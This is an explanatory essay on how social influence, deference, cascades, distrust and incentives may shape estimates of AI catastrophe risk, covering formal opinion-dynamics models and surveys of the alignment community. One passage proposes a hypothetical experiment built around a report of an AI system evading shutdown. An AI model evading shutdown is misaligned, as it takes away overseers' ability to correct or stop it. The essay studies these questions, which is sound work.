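A machine-learning department where most people think the risk is low also meets many of Sunstein's conditions, since its members see each other every day and share a professional identity. Polarization would push their estimates down, but an outsider might not notice, because percentages make changes near zero look small. Falling from 1% to 0.1% changes the odds by the same factor as rising from 10% to 53%.

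## Can careful, honest people talk each other into a wrong estimate?

Careful, honest people can talk each other into a wrong estimate, at least in theory. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have built simple models of people who share opinions or evidence. In several of them, the group can settle on something false even though everyone is honest and nobody cares about fitting in. This can happen because of who listens to whom, or just because of who speaks first. These models show only that the process is possible. Finding out whether it happens among people who worry about AI, or among people who don't, requires evidence from those groups.

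### Averaging other people's opinions

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced one of the simplest models of how people influence each other's opinions. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, and the weights never change (Wolitzky, 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*). If three people start with p(doom) estimates of 2%, 10% and 60% and weigh all three equally, they all reach 24% after one round and stay there.

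None of them has learned anything new about AI, yet the person who began at 2% has multiplied their odds by about 15. That could be reasonable if the other two knew something important, but the rule gives 24% whether or not they did. Averaging percentages also gives high estimates more influence. If the three had averaged the logarithms of their odds instead, they would have agreed on 13%.

Unequal weights can let one person nearly decide the result. Suppose the person at 60% is widely respected. Each of the other two gives that person's opinion half the weight and splits the rest equally between their own opinion and the other's. The respected person puts 90% of the weight on their own opinion and 5% on each of the others. The group eventually agrees on 51%, because the respected person's first opinion counts for five-sixths of the result. If the person at 2% had been the respected one instead,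 the same three opinions would have led to 7.5%.

Agreement is easy to reach in this model. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), show that a group always reaches it if any two members both give some weight to the same third person. One writer whom everybody reads would be enough. A large group can still agree on a wrong estimate. Golub and Jackson, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks*, identify one obstacle to the wisdom of large groups as "prominent families", small circles that everyone else listens to and whose errors therefore don't average out as the group grows.

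Part of the problem is that people in the model respond to their neighbours afresh in every round, so they count the same information many times, as Zollman (2025) points out in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field. They overcount information from the best-connected people most. Laboratory groups have also leaned towards the first guesses of their well-connected members.

People also hold on to their first opinions, which DeGroot's rule doesn't account for. Hegselmann and Krause describe a variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen that does. If each of the three people above gives half the weight to their original estimate and half to the group's current average, they end at 13%, 17% and 42%, which is closer together than they started but still not in agreement.

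Averaging cannot take anyone beyond the most extreme opinion in the group, and with equal weights it does not change the group's mean. It therefore cannot explain why the laboratory groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, unless the more extreme members carried more weight. But it could explain how a newcomer moves from 2% to 24% among worried people, or from 24% to 2% among people who aren't worried.

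### Listening only to people who roughly agree

Few people give any weight to an opinion they find absurd. Hegselmann and Krause therefore studied a rule they call bounded confidence, under which each person averages only the opinions within a fixed distance of their own.

Suppose six people start with estimates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and in each round everyone adopts the average of all estimates within 15 percentage points of their own. The lower three agree on about 5% after one round, and the upper three agree on 40% after two. The split is then permanent because the two groups are more than 15 points apart. With a tolerance of 25 points, the person at 30% would have connected the two groups, and all six would have agreed on about 23% after three rounds.

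Hegselmann and Krause simulated the same process with 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. A tolerance of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced full agreement. People at the ends of the range have neighbours only on one side, so they move inwards first and form clumps, which draw in others until a gap opens in the middle. The two camps end up less extreme than their most extreme members started out, again the opposite of what happens in polarizing discussion groups.

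A group's average estimate drifts if its members listen more readily to people above them than below them, or the reverse. Four people with estimates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% average 16%. If each listens to anyone up to 15 points higher but only up to 5 points lower, they all end at 26%. This might describe a group whose members see a high number as a sign of understanding the problem and a low one as naive. Members of a sceptical group might do the reverse, which would move their average down.

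The rule depends heavily on the scale used to compare estimates. In percentage points, 0.1% is closer to 10% than 10% is to 25%, even though the odds at 10% are over a hundred times those at 0.1%. People would form different camps if they compared estimates by ratio instead of by percentage points.

Under the basic rule, the truth also has no effect on anyone's opinion. Hegselmann and Krause later added a pull towards the right answer for some or all members. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) reports that everyone in that version eventually finds the truth if each person feels even a slight pull. Experiments and measurements provide such a pull in much of science, but it is very weak for the probability of human extinction by 2100.

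### Why the third person ignores their own judgement

People often see what a colleague does, such as signing an open letter or leaving a job at an AI company, without hearing why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses what happens when people make such choices one after another. In an informational cascade, a person does best to copy earlier choices whatever their own information suggests.

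We can put numbers on their argument with a line of people who must each decide whether to sign a statement that AI is seriously dangerous. The statement is initially as likely to be true as false. Each person studies the question alone and forms an impression that has a 70% chance of being right.

1. The first person thinks the danger is serious and signs. Everyone can work out what that person's impression was.
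2. The second person signs too. They may have had the same impression. Or they may have had the opposite one, which would exactly cancel the first person's and leave them to toss a coin.
3. The third person's own impression is that there is no serious danger. The first signature multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3. The second might have come from a coin toss, so it multiplies them by only 1.3. The third person's impression multiplies them by 3/7, which cancels the first signature. The odds are now 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%, so the third person signs.

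The fourth person learns nothing from the third signature, because the third person would have signed anyway. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third and signs too, as does everyone after them. If the first two people had declined to sign, everyone else would have declined for the same reason.

If each person's impression is right 70% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives a long line of people about a 25% chance of ending in the wrong cascade. One person judging alone is wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand careful people in such a line do only slightly better than one. If 101 of them shared their impressions and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

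A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If the first person's impression is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second person should copy the first even when their own impression differs, and so should everyone after them. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when everyone is equally well informed.

Cascades break easily, though, because they rest on what a few people knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public evidence can make people use their own judgement again even if it is weaker than one person's private impression. In one of their calculations, where each person's private impression is right 75% of the time, 81% of lines of people were in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. An average of one public release of evidence per thousand people raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%. The wish to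 fit in, by contrast, grows stronger as more people join. If modest news suddenly changes many people's behaviour, that is a sign of a cascade.

Cascades probably don't explain much about p(doom) itself, because they depend on coarse choices such as signing or not signing. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that people who can choose from a continuous range generally converge on the right answer, because small differences between their choices reveal what each person knew. Someone who would have said 20% alone, but says 35% after hearing others, still passes on some information. Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% loses some of that information. Cascades are more plausible for decisions such as joining a field, backing a campaign or deciding that a subject isn't worth reading about.

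### Ten people and one essay

Hearing people's stated beliefs doesn't solve the problem if those beliefs have a common origin, as with the five friends who had all read the same essay. If someone at 5% talks to ten worried people, each of whom alone would double the odds, the result depends on how many separate sources lie behind the ten:

| Sources behind the ten people | Odds multiplied by | New estimate |
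|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 1,024 | 98% |
| Three essays | 8 | 30% |
| One essay | 2 | 9.5% |

The last row assumes that the ten people add no evidence beyond the essay itself. If each had searched it for mistakes and found none, their agreement would be stronger evidence than the row assumes, though still far weaker than ten separate investigations.

A listener who doesn't know which row applies can treat the agreement itself as evidence about that. Suppose anyone judging alone has a 60% chance of being worried if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't, which again gives a likelihood ratio of two. Even if catastrophe is coming, ten independent people will all be worried only about 0.6% of the time, whereas ten people who all follow one essay will always be unanimous. Unanimous worry therefore makes a shared essay much more likely than it seemed before. A listener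 who began 99% sure that the ten were independent, and thought that otherwise they had all copied one essay, should end with an estimate of about 17% for catastrophe.

If instead seven of the ten are worried and three are not, they can't all have copied the same essay, and the estimate should rise to about 56%. The three dissenters are evidence against catastrophe, but they also show that the other seven were thinking for themselves. Real groups fall between total independence and total copying, so the exact figures don't apply to them. Still, a community where some well-informed members disagree deserves more deference than one where nobody does.

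The same applies when sceptics agree. Suppose a listener starts at 5% and halves the odds for each independent opinion from an unworried engineer. Ten engineers who had each looked into the matter separately should lower the estimate to 0.005%, but if all ten are repeating one professor's lecture, it should fall only to 2.6%.

### When sharing the evidence itself goes wrong

Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group can be misled even when its members share evidence instead of conclusions. He used a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which people choose between a familiar option and a new one, and learn about the new one only if somebody tries it.

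In his example, four medical researchers give probabilities of 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% that a new treatment is better than the old one, and each works on the treatment they think is better. The new treatment really is better, but the two researchers who test it both get unlucky results, each with a likelihood ratio of two-thirds. The four share their results and update correctly, to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four are now below 50%, so none of them tests the new treatment again or discovers the mistake.

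Two such unlucky results would occur 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56% and she would have kept testing. In Zollman's simulations, groups in a ring, where each person heard only from two neighbours, took much longer than groups where everyone heard from everyone, but they reached the truth more often.

Zollman's result became a popular argument for keeping some researchers apart, but it holds only under narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his simulations with other settings. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points when the better option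 succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and needed about 20 rounds, while the ring was right 100% of the time and needed 1,977.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is difficult because there are few researchers, little data and options of nearly equal quality. Even then, they prefer other solutions, such as stricter standards of evidence or a few stubborn people who keep testing an unpopular option. In his 2025 review, Zollman also says that the value of diverse opinions depends critically on how hard the problem is.

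The study of AI catastrophe has been difficult in this sense, with few people and little data for most of its history. But nobody can run 1,000 trials of human extinction, so the model fits narrower questions better, such as whether a particular training method makes AI systems more honest. On those questions, whoever stops testing risks getting stuck on a wrong answer. If a field dismisses the risk after a few reassuring results and never looks for dangerous behaviour again, it will not find any. The alignment community could make the same mistake by giving up on a safety method after a few early failures.

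### How distrust splits a community

O'Connor and Weatherall used almost the same model to ask why scientists with the same data and the same goals can stay divided for decades. One of their examples is chronic Lyme disease, where two groups of doctors both want to help patients but discount each other's studies. In the model, everyone sees everyone's results and reports them honestly. The only change is that people are less sure of a result when it comes from someone whose opinion is far from their own. They then update like this:

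new estimate = trust × (estimate if the result is real) + (1 − trust) × (estimate if it is not)

O'Connor and Weatherall follow two researchers who start out 60% and 30% confident that a new method is better. The method succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. The first researcher tries it ten times, gets seven successes and becomes 88% confident. If the second were certain that the reported result was real, she would rise to 68%. But she trusts it less because their opinions started 30 points apart. Under the distrust setting that reproduces O'Connor and Weatherall's figures, she thinks there is only about a 46% chance that the result is real. If it isn't, her estimate would be 26%. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, gives 45%.

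Both researchers moved towards the truth, but the gap between them grew from 30 points to 43, so she will trust the next result even less. At this level of distrust, people more than 50 points apart ignore each other's evidence completely.

Without distrust, every simulated community eventually agreed, usually on the truth. With distrust, 50% of runs ended in a lasting split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the chosen settings. But more distrust reliably left more people with the false belief.

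In a harsher version, people treat a distrusted colleague's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite. This version produced slightly more splits, but it is less realistic as a general account, since Guess and Coppock found no such backlash.

Some distrust is sensible. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, whose real purpose was propaganda. Trusting all evidence equally would have left scientists open to such manipulation. They suggest that a better rule is to doubt sources whose results persistently differ from those of most other sources, which doesn't require anyone to assume that their own opinion is right. They also propose asking a neutral group to review the evidence, in the hope that both sides would trust the group more than they trust each other.

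### Agreement that is only on the surface

In the models so far, everyone acts on their own beliefs. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) added a wish to act like one's neighbours. Suppose a doctor scores each treatment by the success rate she expects, adding two percentage points for each neighbour who uses it and subtracting two for each who doesn't. She believes a new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. If three of her four neighbours use the old treatment, it scores 54 and the new one 51, so she uses the old one even though she believes it is worse.

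When nobody cared about fitting in, 96% of simulated ten-person groups reached agreement on the truth. When members had a fairly strong wish to fit in, the whole group took the better action only 55% of the time. When that wish was very strong, all the members acted alike in 99% of runs but actually agreed in only about 16%, and the rest had hidden dissenters. So a field where everyone publicly dismisses AI risk, or everyone publicly fears it, may be much less united than it looks.

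### Which models fit the two communities?

Each model would leave different traces, and most of them are things that researchers could look for.

| Model | In an alignment community | In a sceptical one | What would show that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Newcomers rise towards respected members' numbers | Newcomers sink towards them | Estimates bunch together although nobody reports hearing a new argument |
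| Bounded confidence | Members stop following people with much lower estimates | Members stop following people with much higher ones | Estimates form clusters with few people in between |
| Cascade | People change careers because others did | People skip the subject because senior colleagues did | A few early choices predict later ones, and modest news reverses many of them |
| Shared source | Many worried people, few original arguments | Many dismissals, one or two rebuttals | Citations lead back to the same works, and people questioned separately give the same reasons |
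| Early lock-in | Researchers drop a safety method too soon | Researchers stop testing for danger too soon | Work on an option ends across a whole field after a few results |
| Distrust | Members discount reassuring studies by sceptics | Members discount alarming studies by safety researchers | The same result counts for less when it comes from the other side |

The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project disagreed widely from the start, which would be unlikely if they had thoroughly averaged their opinions in one large group. Their disagreement is consistent with people holding on to their first opinions or belonging to smaller circles. They also gave conflicting reasons, which suggests that they weren't all repeating one essay, though the basic case they accepted could still have come from a handful of writers.

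The two camps failed to move towards each other, as models of bounded confidence and distrust predict. But Bayes' rule also allows this, so the stalemate is at most weak evidence for those models. The recent narrowing of the gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI's impact is evidence against strong distrust, because the gap should have lasted if each group had dismissed whatever the other found convincing. However, those two groups started much closer together than the camps of 2023, and in the distrust model people who start close together end up agreeing.

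Most of these models also leave out the content of arguments, which both communities say matters most. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) points out that the test results people share in models like Zollman's are only a very limited form of argument. A person who reads a good objection may see that a premise is false, and no averaging rule or count of successes represents that. Citation records could show where an argument came from, but not whether the people who repeat it have understood it.

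Distrust would be the easiest of the six to test directly. Researchers could give people from both camps the same report of an AI system evading shutdown, telling a random half that it came from a safety organisation and the rest that it came from a well-known sceptic's laboratory. A second report, in which a system passes every safety test, would show whether worried people discount good news in the same way.

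## How does the alignment community handle deference and dissent?

Members of the alignment community disagree widely and openly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they rarely disagree about whether the risk is serious. The wide range of estimates suggests that members don't simply copy each other's numbers. Their agreement that the risk is serious is harder to interpret, because it could come from evidence, social pressure, or self-selection, since people who disagree have little reason to join.

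### An outside study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues ask which social, intellectual and organisational practices built the community and keep it going. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

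Their introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a student organisation, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and humanity's future, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. She gets her arguments, career plans and social life from the same people, so even she could not easily tell which had changed her mind. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the study an ethnography and says it describes close-knit networks, shared jargon, reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of monoculture.

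Ahmed said in an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that people had often told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Evidently, the community doesn't demand full agreement from everyone. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. If that is common, outsiders may mistake several endorsements from one community for independent opinions.

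A study like this can show how beliefs might spread, but not whether anyone's p(doom) changed as a result. It also has no comparison group, and most research fields have their own jargon, mentors and funders. Ahmed's fellow critics also form a fairly close circle. Her paper appeared in a special issue for work on AI and power that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and the contributors reviewed each other's papers.

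Someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong and got three comments. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't find its main point, the poster explained that it was someone else's paper, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody attacked the study or discussed whether it was accurate.

Some members have similar worries about recruitment. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people can leave an outreach event confused but still believing its conclusions. It also says that people may be able to do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. That is reasonable, since a hospital accountant can be good at the job without knowing any medicine. But just as the accountant's belief that a treatment works is not a second medical opinion, a recruit's p(doom) shouldn't count as a separate judgement if it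 came entirely from the organisers.

*Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a "pyramid scheme argument" for recruiting, in which anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. If everyone followed it, nobody would do the research. One forum proposal was to develop an optimised curriculum for convincing influential people that alignment is important. These posts show what some organisers intended or feared, but they don't measure how many recruits had weighed the counterarguments.

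### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles from the more serious problem of echo chambers. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear other voices, perhaps by accident. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, so criticism reaches them but has little effect. Nguyen argues that showing people outside evidence can break up a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. Even someone who reasons carefully can be trapped in an echo chamber if she trusts the wrong people.

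The best measurements concern the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that mostly studies present harms such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Many AI ethics researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers from the two fields on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, and 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers did not refer to the other field at all. Only about 6 safety papers (0.34%) and about 26 ethics papers (1.48%) rejected the other field outright.

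This looks much more like two bubbles than two echo chambers. Much of the silence is probably ordinary specialisation, since a paper on making robots explore safely has no reason to discuss racial bias. People may also express distrust in conversation and on social media instead of in papers. The scores are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample by hand, the initial agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found them convincing, so part of the final agreement may be deference to the model.

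Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. They also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, and conclude that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the authors' labels at random, that share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, not the divide between the fields.

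The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation as well. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes them more likely to get the same label. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

Neither study provides much direct evidence about p(doom). Researchers in AI ethics mostly dispute which harms deserve attention, and someone could agree with them and still give extinction a 10% chance. Some of their criticism does affect the probability, such as the argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that real systems often lack. A safety researcher who never reads the ethics literature will miss that argument.

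Some habits in the alignment community resemble those of an echo chamber. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention people who dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers", which gives newcomers a reason to discount these researchers before reading their work. The complaint that critics haven't engaged with the arguments can have the same effect, even when it is true. But in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, then a large funder of the community, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that substantially changed its estimates of AI risk in either direction. The fund collapsed before it could award them. The offer suggests that the fund did not distrust all outsiders, although it would still have chosen who judged the entries.

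It is also easy to find critics who distrust the other side in advance. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra compared academics' suspicion of AI safety to people's suspicion of religious recruiters. Someone who suspects a speaker of recruiting tends to ask what the speaker wants before asking whether the argument is sound. In the interview for Hendrix, Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the special issue, said that the vision of moving beyond human biology was so wrong that it was "not even worth saying it's wrong". His fellow editor, Jenna Burrell, refused to debate on terms set by people with such visions.

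Metcalf and Burrell were rejecting a picture of utopia, which is a separate question from how likely catastrophe is. But Ahmed described the urgency of AI safety as "manufactured", and a student who heard all three might well conclude that there was no need to read the case for the risk. Their fellow guest Émile Torres, by contrast, spent ten years in the movement, often working on AI safety, before turning against it. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) also engages with the case, reviewing the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk before arguing that attention should shift to how society uses AI.

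Machine-learning departments where most people dismiss the risk may be closer to bubbles. Nearly two-thirds of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, which suggests they had not encountered the argument. Others use "doomer" as an insult, which is closer to an echo chamber. Nobody seems to have measured how common either pattern is in such departments.

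### Independent impressions

Some members of the alignment community try to limit the damage from deference by giving two estimates. The first, their independent impression, is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone. The second, their all-things-considered view, also takes other people's opinions into account and is usually the better guide to action.

If three members have independent impressions of 2%, 10% and 60% and average them, all three will report 24%. A newcomer who hears only that number may treat it as three separate confirmations. If the members had reported their independent impressions instead, the newcomer would have seen how much they disagreed.

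The practice requires people to separate their own thinking from other people's, which is hard. Friends recommend what to read and which objections to take seriously, so they can influence a reader before the reader has formed any impression. People can also misremember their earlier views, as participants in discussions of American presidents did.

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked 17 specialists to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. They opposed the field's standard views more often than the interviewer had expected, which suggests that deference usually hides some disagreement. However, all 17 were already at least partly convinced of the risk, so the interviews could not show whether that belief itself depends on deference.

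Other members worry that many estimates trace back to a few people, as in the models where a shared essay or a prominent writer misleads everyone. Researchers who surveyed 75 specialists in 2021 tried to include only people who had taken the time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, presumably because they expected that some people in the field had not. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad, formerly of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that effective altruists rely on high estimates of existential risk that have too little evidence behind them.

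Research practices may encourage deference as well. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Readers therefore have to trust the people who wrote the papers, though nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing independent checks could be as high as 28%.

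### How far members disagree

Three surveys give an idea of how widely estimates vary. Their questions differed, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Survey | People | Median | Mean | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger's, 2021 | 44 | 30% | 40% | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended |
| Specialists with their own views, 2021 | 75 | 10% | 23% | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse |
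| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |

The two surveys from 2021 covered much the same community, but the second survey's median estimate was a third of the median in Bensinger's. The second survey also included misuse, which should have made its estimates higher. Bensinger worked at MIRI, as did 5 of the 27 people in his survey who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the second survey. The second survey also made people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal.

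In Bensinger's survey, MIRI's staff gave a mean estimate of 80%, while people who named a different employer gave 28%. Only five respondents were from MIRI, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, one would expect a gap this large if people conform to their colleagues more than to the community as a whole, or if MIRI hires people who already share its pessimism.

One reader of Bensinger's results admitted to feeling social pressure to give lower estimates. This reader had twice given uncharacteristically low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive soon when talking to people who might find high numbers off-putting. The reader had also felt uneasy about answering 65% in an apparently anonymous survey where reputable colleagues would probably say 10%.

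If many people felt the same way, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. Another reader had collected about fifteen earlier estimates, mostly from people at the same organisations, and Bensinger's anonymous survey ranked fourth highest among them. But three earlier anonymous surveys gave lower results than his. At least one person felt this pressure, then, but the estimates show no consistent sign of it. A proper test would compare the same people's public and private estimates.

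The 2026 survey covered people at a small gathering for leaders in the field, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) was 24 percentage points. This spread limits how much they can have conformed. If everyone had moved halfway towards the group's mean, their original estimates would have had a standard deviation of just over 48 points, which is impossible for 59 probabilities with a mean of 34%, even if every answer was 0% or 100%. Smaller shifts are possible, and so is stronger conformity within a circle of friends or colleagues.

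The same spread doesn't explain why everyone was worried. Nobody gave an estimate below 5%, although about four in ten AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI lower than that. If social pressure only required members to treat the danger as serious, they could comply by answering 10% or 90%. Selection would produce the same floor without any pressure, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to become a leader in preventing it.

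A critic of the 2026 survey described how such an event can amplify existing opinions. The organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, encourage them to read memos by central figures, poll them, and then present the results as the views of the field's leaders. Those surveyed agreed most strongly that the field should do more about humans using AI to seize power, which 43 of the 59 supported. Several widely read memos had argued for this.

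An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The organiser did not have complete data on this. Comparing the answers of people who had and hadn't opened the memos would help to show who was right. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the alignment community formed around. This is some evidence against uniformity, though some attendees may only have meant that other problems were more neglected.

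Another critic listed five schools of thought that the event should have represented, including MIRI's, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee estimated that about half were decently represented. Some of the missing people would have given very high estimates, so a more representative event might have shown an even wider spread.

The community has also argued in public for years without settling its main disputes. In late 2021 MIRI published long conversations in which Eliezer Yudkowsky debated less pessimistic alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo. They discussed how hard it would be to align a very capable AI and whether progress would be gradual or sudden, without reaching agreement. They had read much of the same work and knew each other's arguments well, yet their risk estimates still differed after years of immersion.

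Yudkowsky and Christiano found a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would improve at mathematics by a likelihood ratio of two or more. The result is much weaker evidence about their dispute over alignment, and neither had ever thought the danger from AI negligible.

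### Money, jobs and friends

The salaries, grants and standing of people who work on AI safety depend on the risk being serious. They may have met many of their friends through the field. An organiser discussing *The case for AI safety capacity building work* noticed how often personal connections and direct encouragement, frequently at workshops, had led people into the field. Someone whose estimate fell to 0.1% might have to find a new job and explain the change to those friends.

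These incentives are well documented, but it is not well documented that they raise anyone's estimate. One commenter on Transformer's article argued that researchers who can't support themselves have to fit their plans to a funder's preferences. That could easily change what they study without changing their p(doom). Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used money from the FTX Future Fund to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. People who pay no attention to a funder's beliefs are unlikely to adopt them to please it.

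The fund's closure after FTX went bankrupt in 2022 was a rough test of how much the community depended on the fund's money. Ahmed had discussed with her co-authors whether the community might dissolve within a year, but in 2024 she described it as bigger than ever. The community's beliefs evidently did not depend on that one donor. However, other funders kept supporting the community, and ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the bankruptcy, so the test can't show what would happen if all the money disappeared.

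Social penalties can also discourage organisations from employing people who are less worried. After three people left a forecasting organisation for a venture that others saw as speeding up AI, one forum writer called the move incredibly damaging to trust in the community and thought their former employer would find it harder to raise money. The writer objected to their actions rather than their beliefs, but a cautious employer might respond by hiring only people who are already alarmed. Its forecasts would then become more pessimistic without anyone changing their mind. The idea that employers have done this is conjecture.

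AI companies have much more money at stake, which mostly gives them a reason to prefer low estimates. If customers, investors and governments think a product might help to kill everyone, the company can expect stricter rules, slower releases and fewer sales. Employees with shares have a personal reason to hope the danger is small. A machine-learning researcher outside these companies may still want to work for one, or may not want to think of their life's work as dangerous.

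The companies' public statements don't always follow this interest. Several of their leaders have warned of extinction. Torres argues in the interview for Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for what the leading companies do, because these companies grew out of the same movements as AI safety. Some critics suspect that frightening statements also advertise how powerful the products are.

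If company money strongly lowered estimates, people in industry should be much more dismissive of the risks than academics. In Field's survey, industry respondents were only slightly more inclined to say the risks are overstated. In Bensinger's survey, the people from OpenAI had a lower mean estimate than the other respondents outside MIRI, but about the same median, and there were few of them. Neither comparison can separate the effect of a salary from that of who chooses to work where. Asking safety researchers for their estimates before and after they move between a charity and an AI company would be more informative, because their pay and colleagues change within weeks, while the evidence about AI mostly stays the same.

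## How should someone adjust on learning that exposure tends to raise estimates?

Someone who learns that exposure to AI risk arguments tends to raise estimates should ask why. If good arguments cause the rise, that person can raise their own estimate before hearing them. If social convergence causes it, they should plan to discount any rise in their own estimate after exposure. Most people will suspect some of each, so they need a way to separate the two.

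### Moving before the evidence arrives

A rational person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone at 5% expects a year of reading to leave them at 20% on average. They already believe the evidence they haven't seen points to 20%, so they should be at 20% now.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), who has worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, used this rule to criticise his own thinking. He had noticed that people became much more worried whenever a better AI model came out, even if they had expected better models. Under the rule, nobody should give more than a one-in-x chance to their probability ever growing x-fold. Someone at 5% should therefore give at most a one-in-four chance to later reaching 20%, because a greater chance would by itself raise the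 average of their possible future estimates above 5%.

The limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to David Thorstad's estimate of a one in five million chance of AI catastrophe. Someone with that estimate can assign at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. The same limit applies in reverse to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% can assign at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

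Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these figures imply a risk of about 8% if such AI arrives. When he imagined standing in front of a machine that was better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards. He says it is better to admit that an old number was wrong than to keep it for the sake of consistency.

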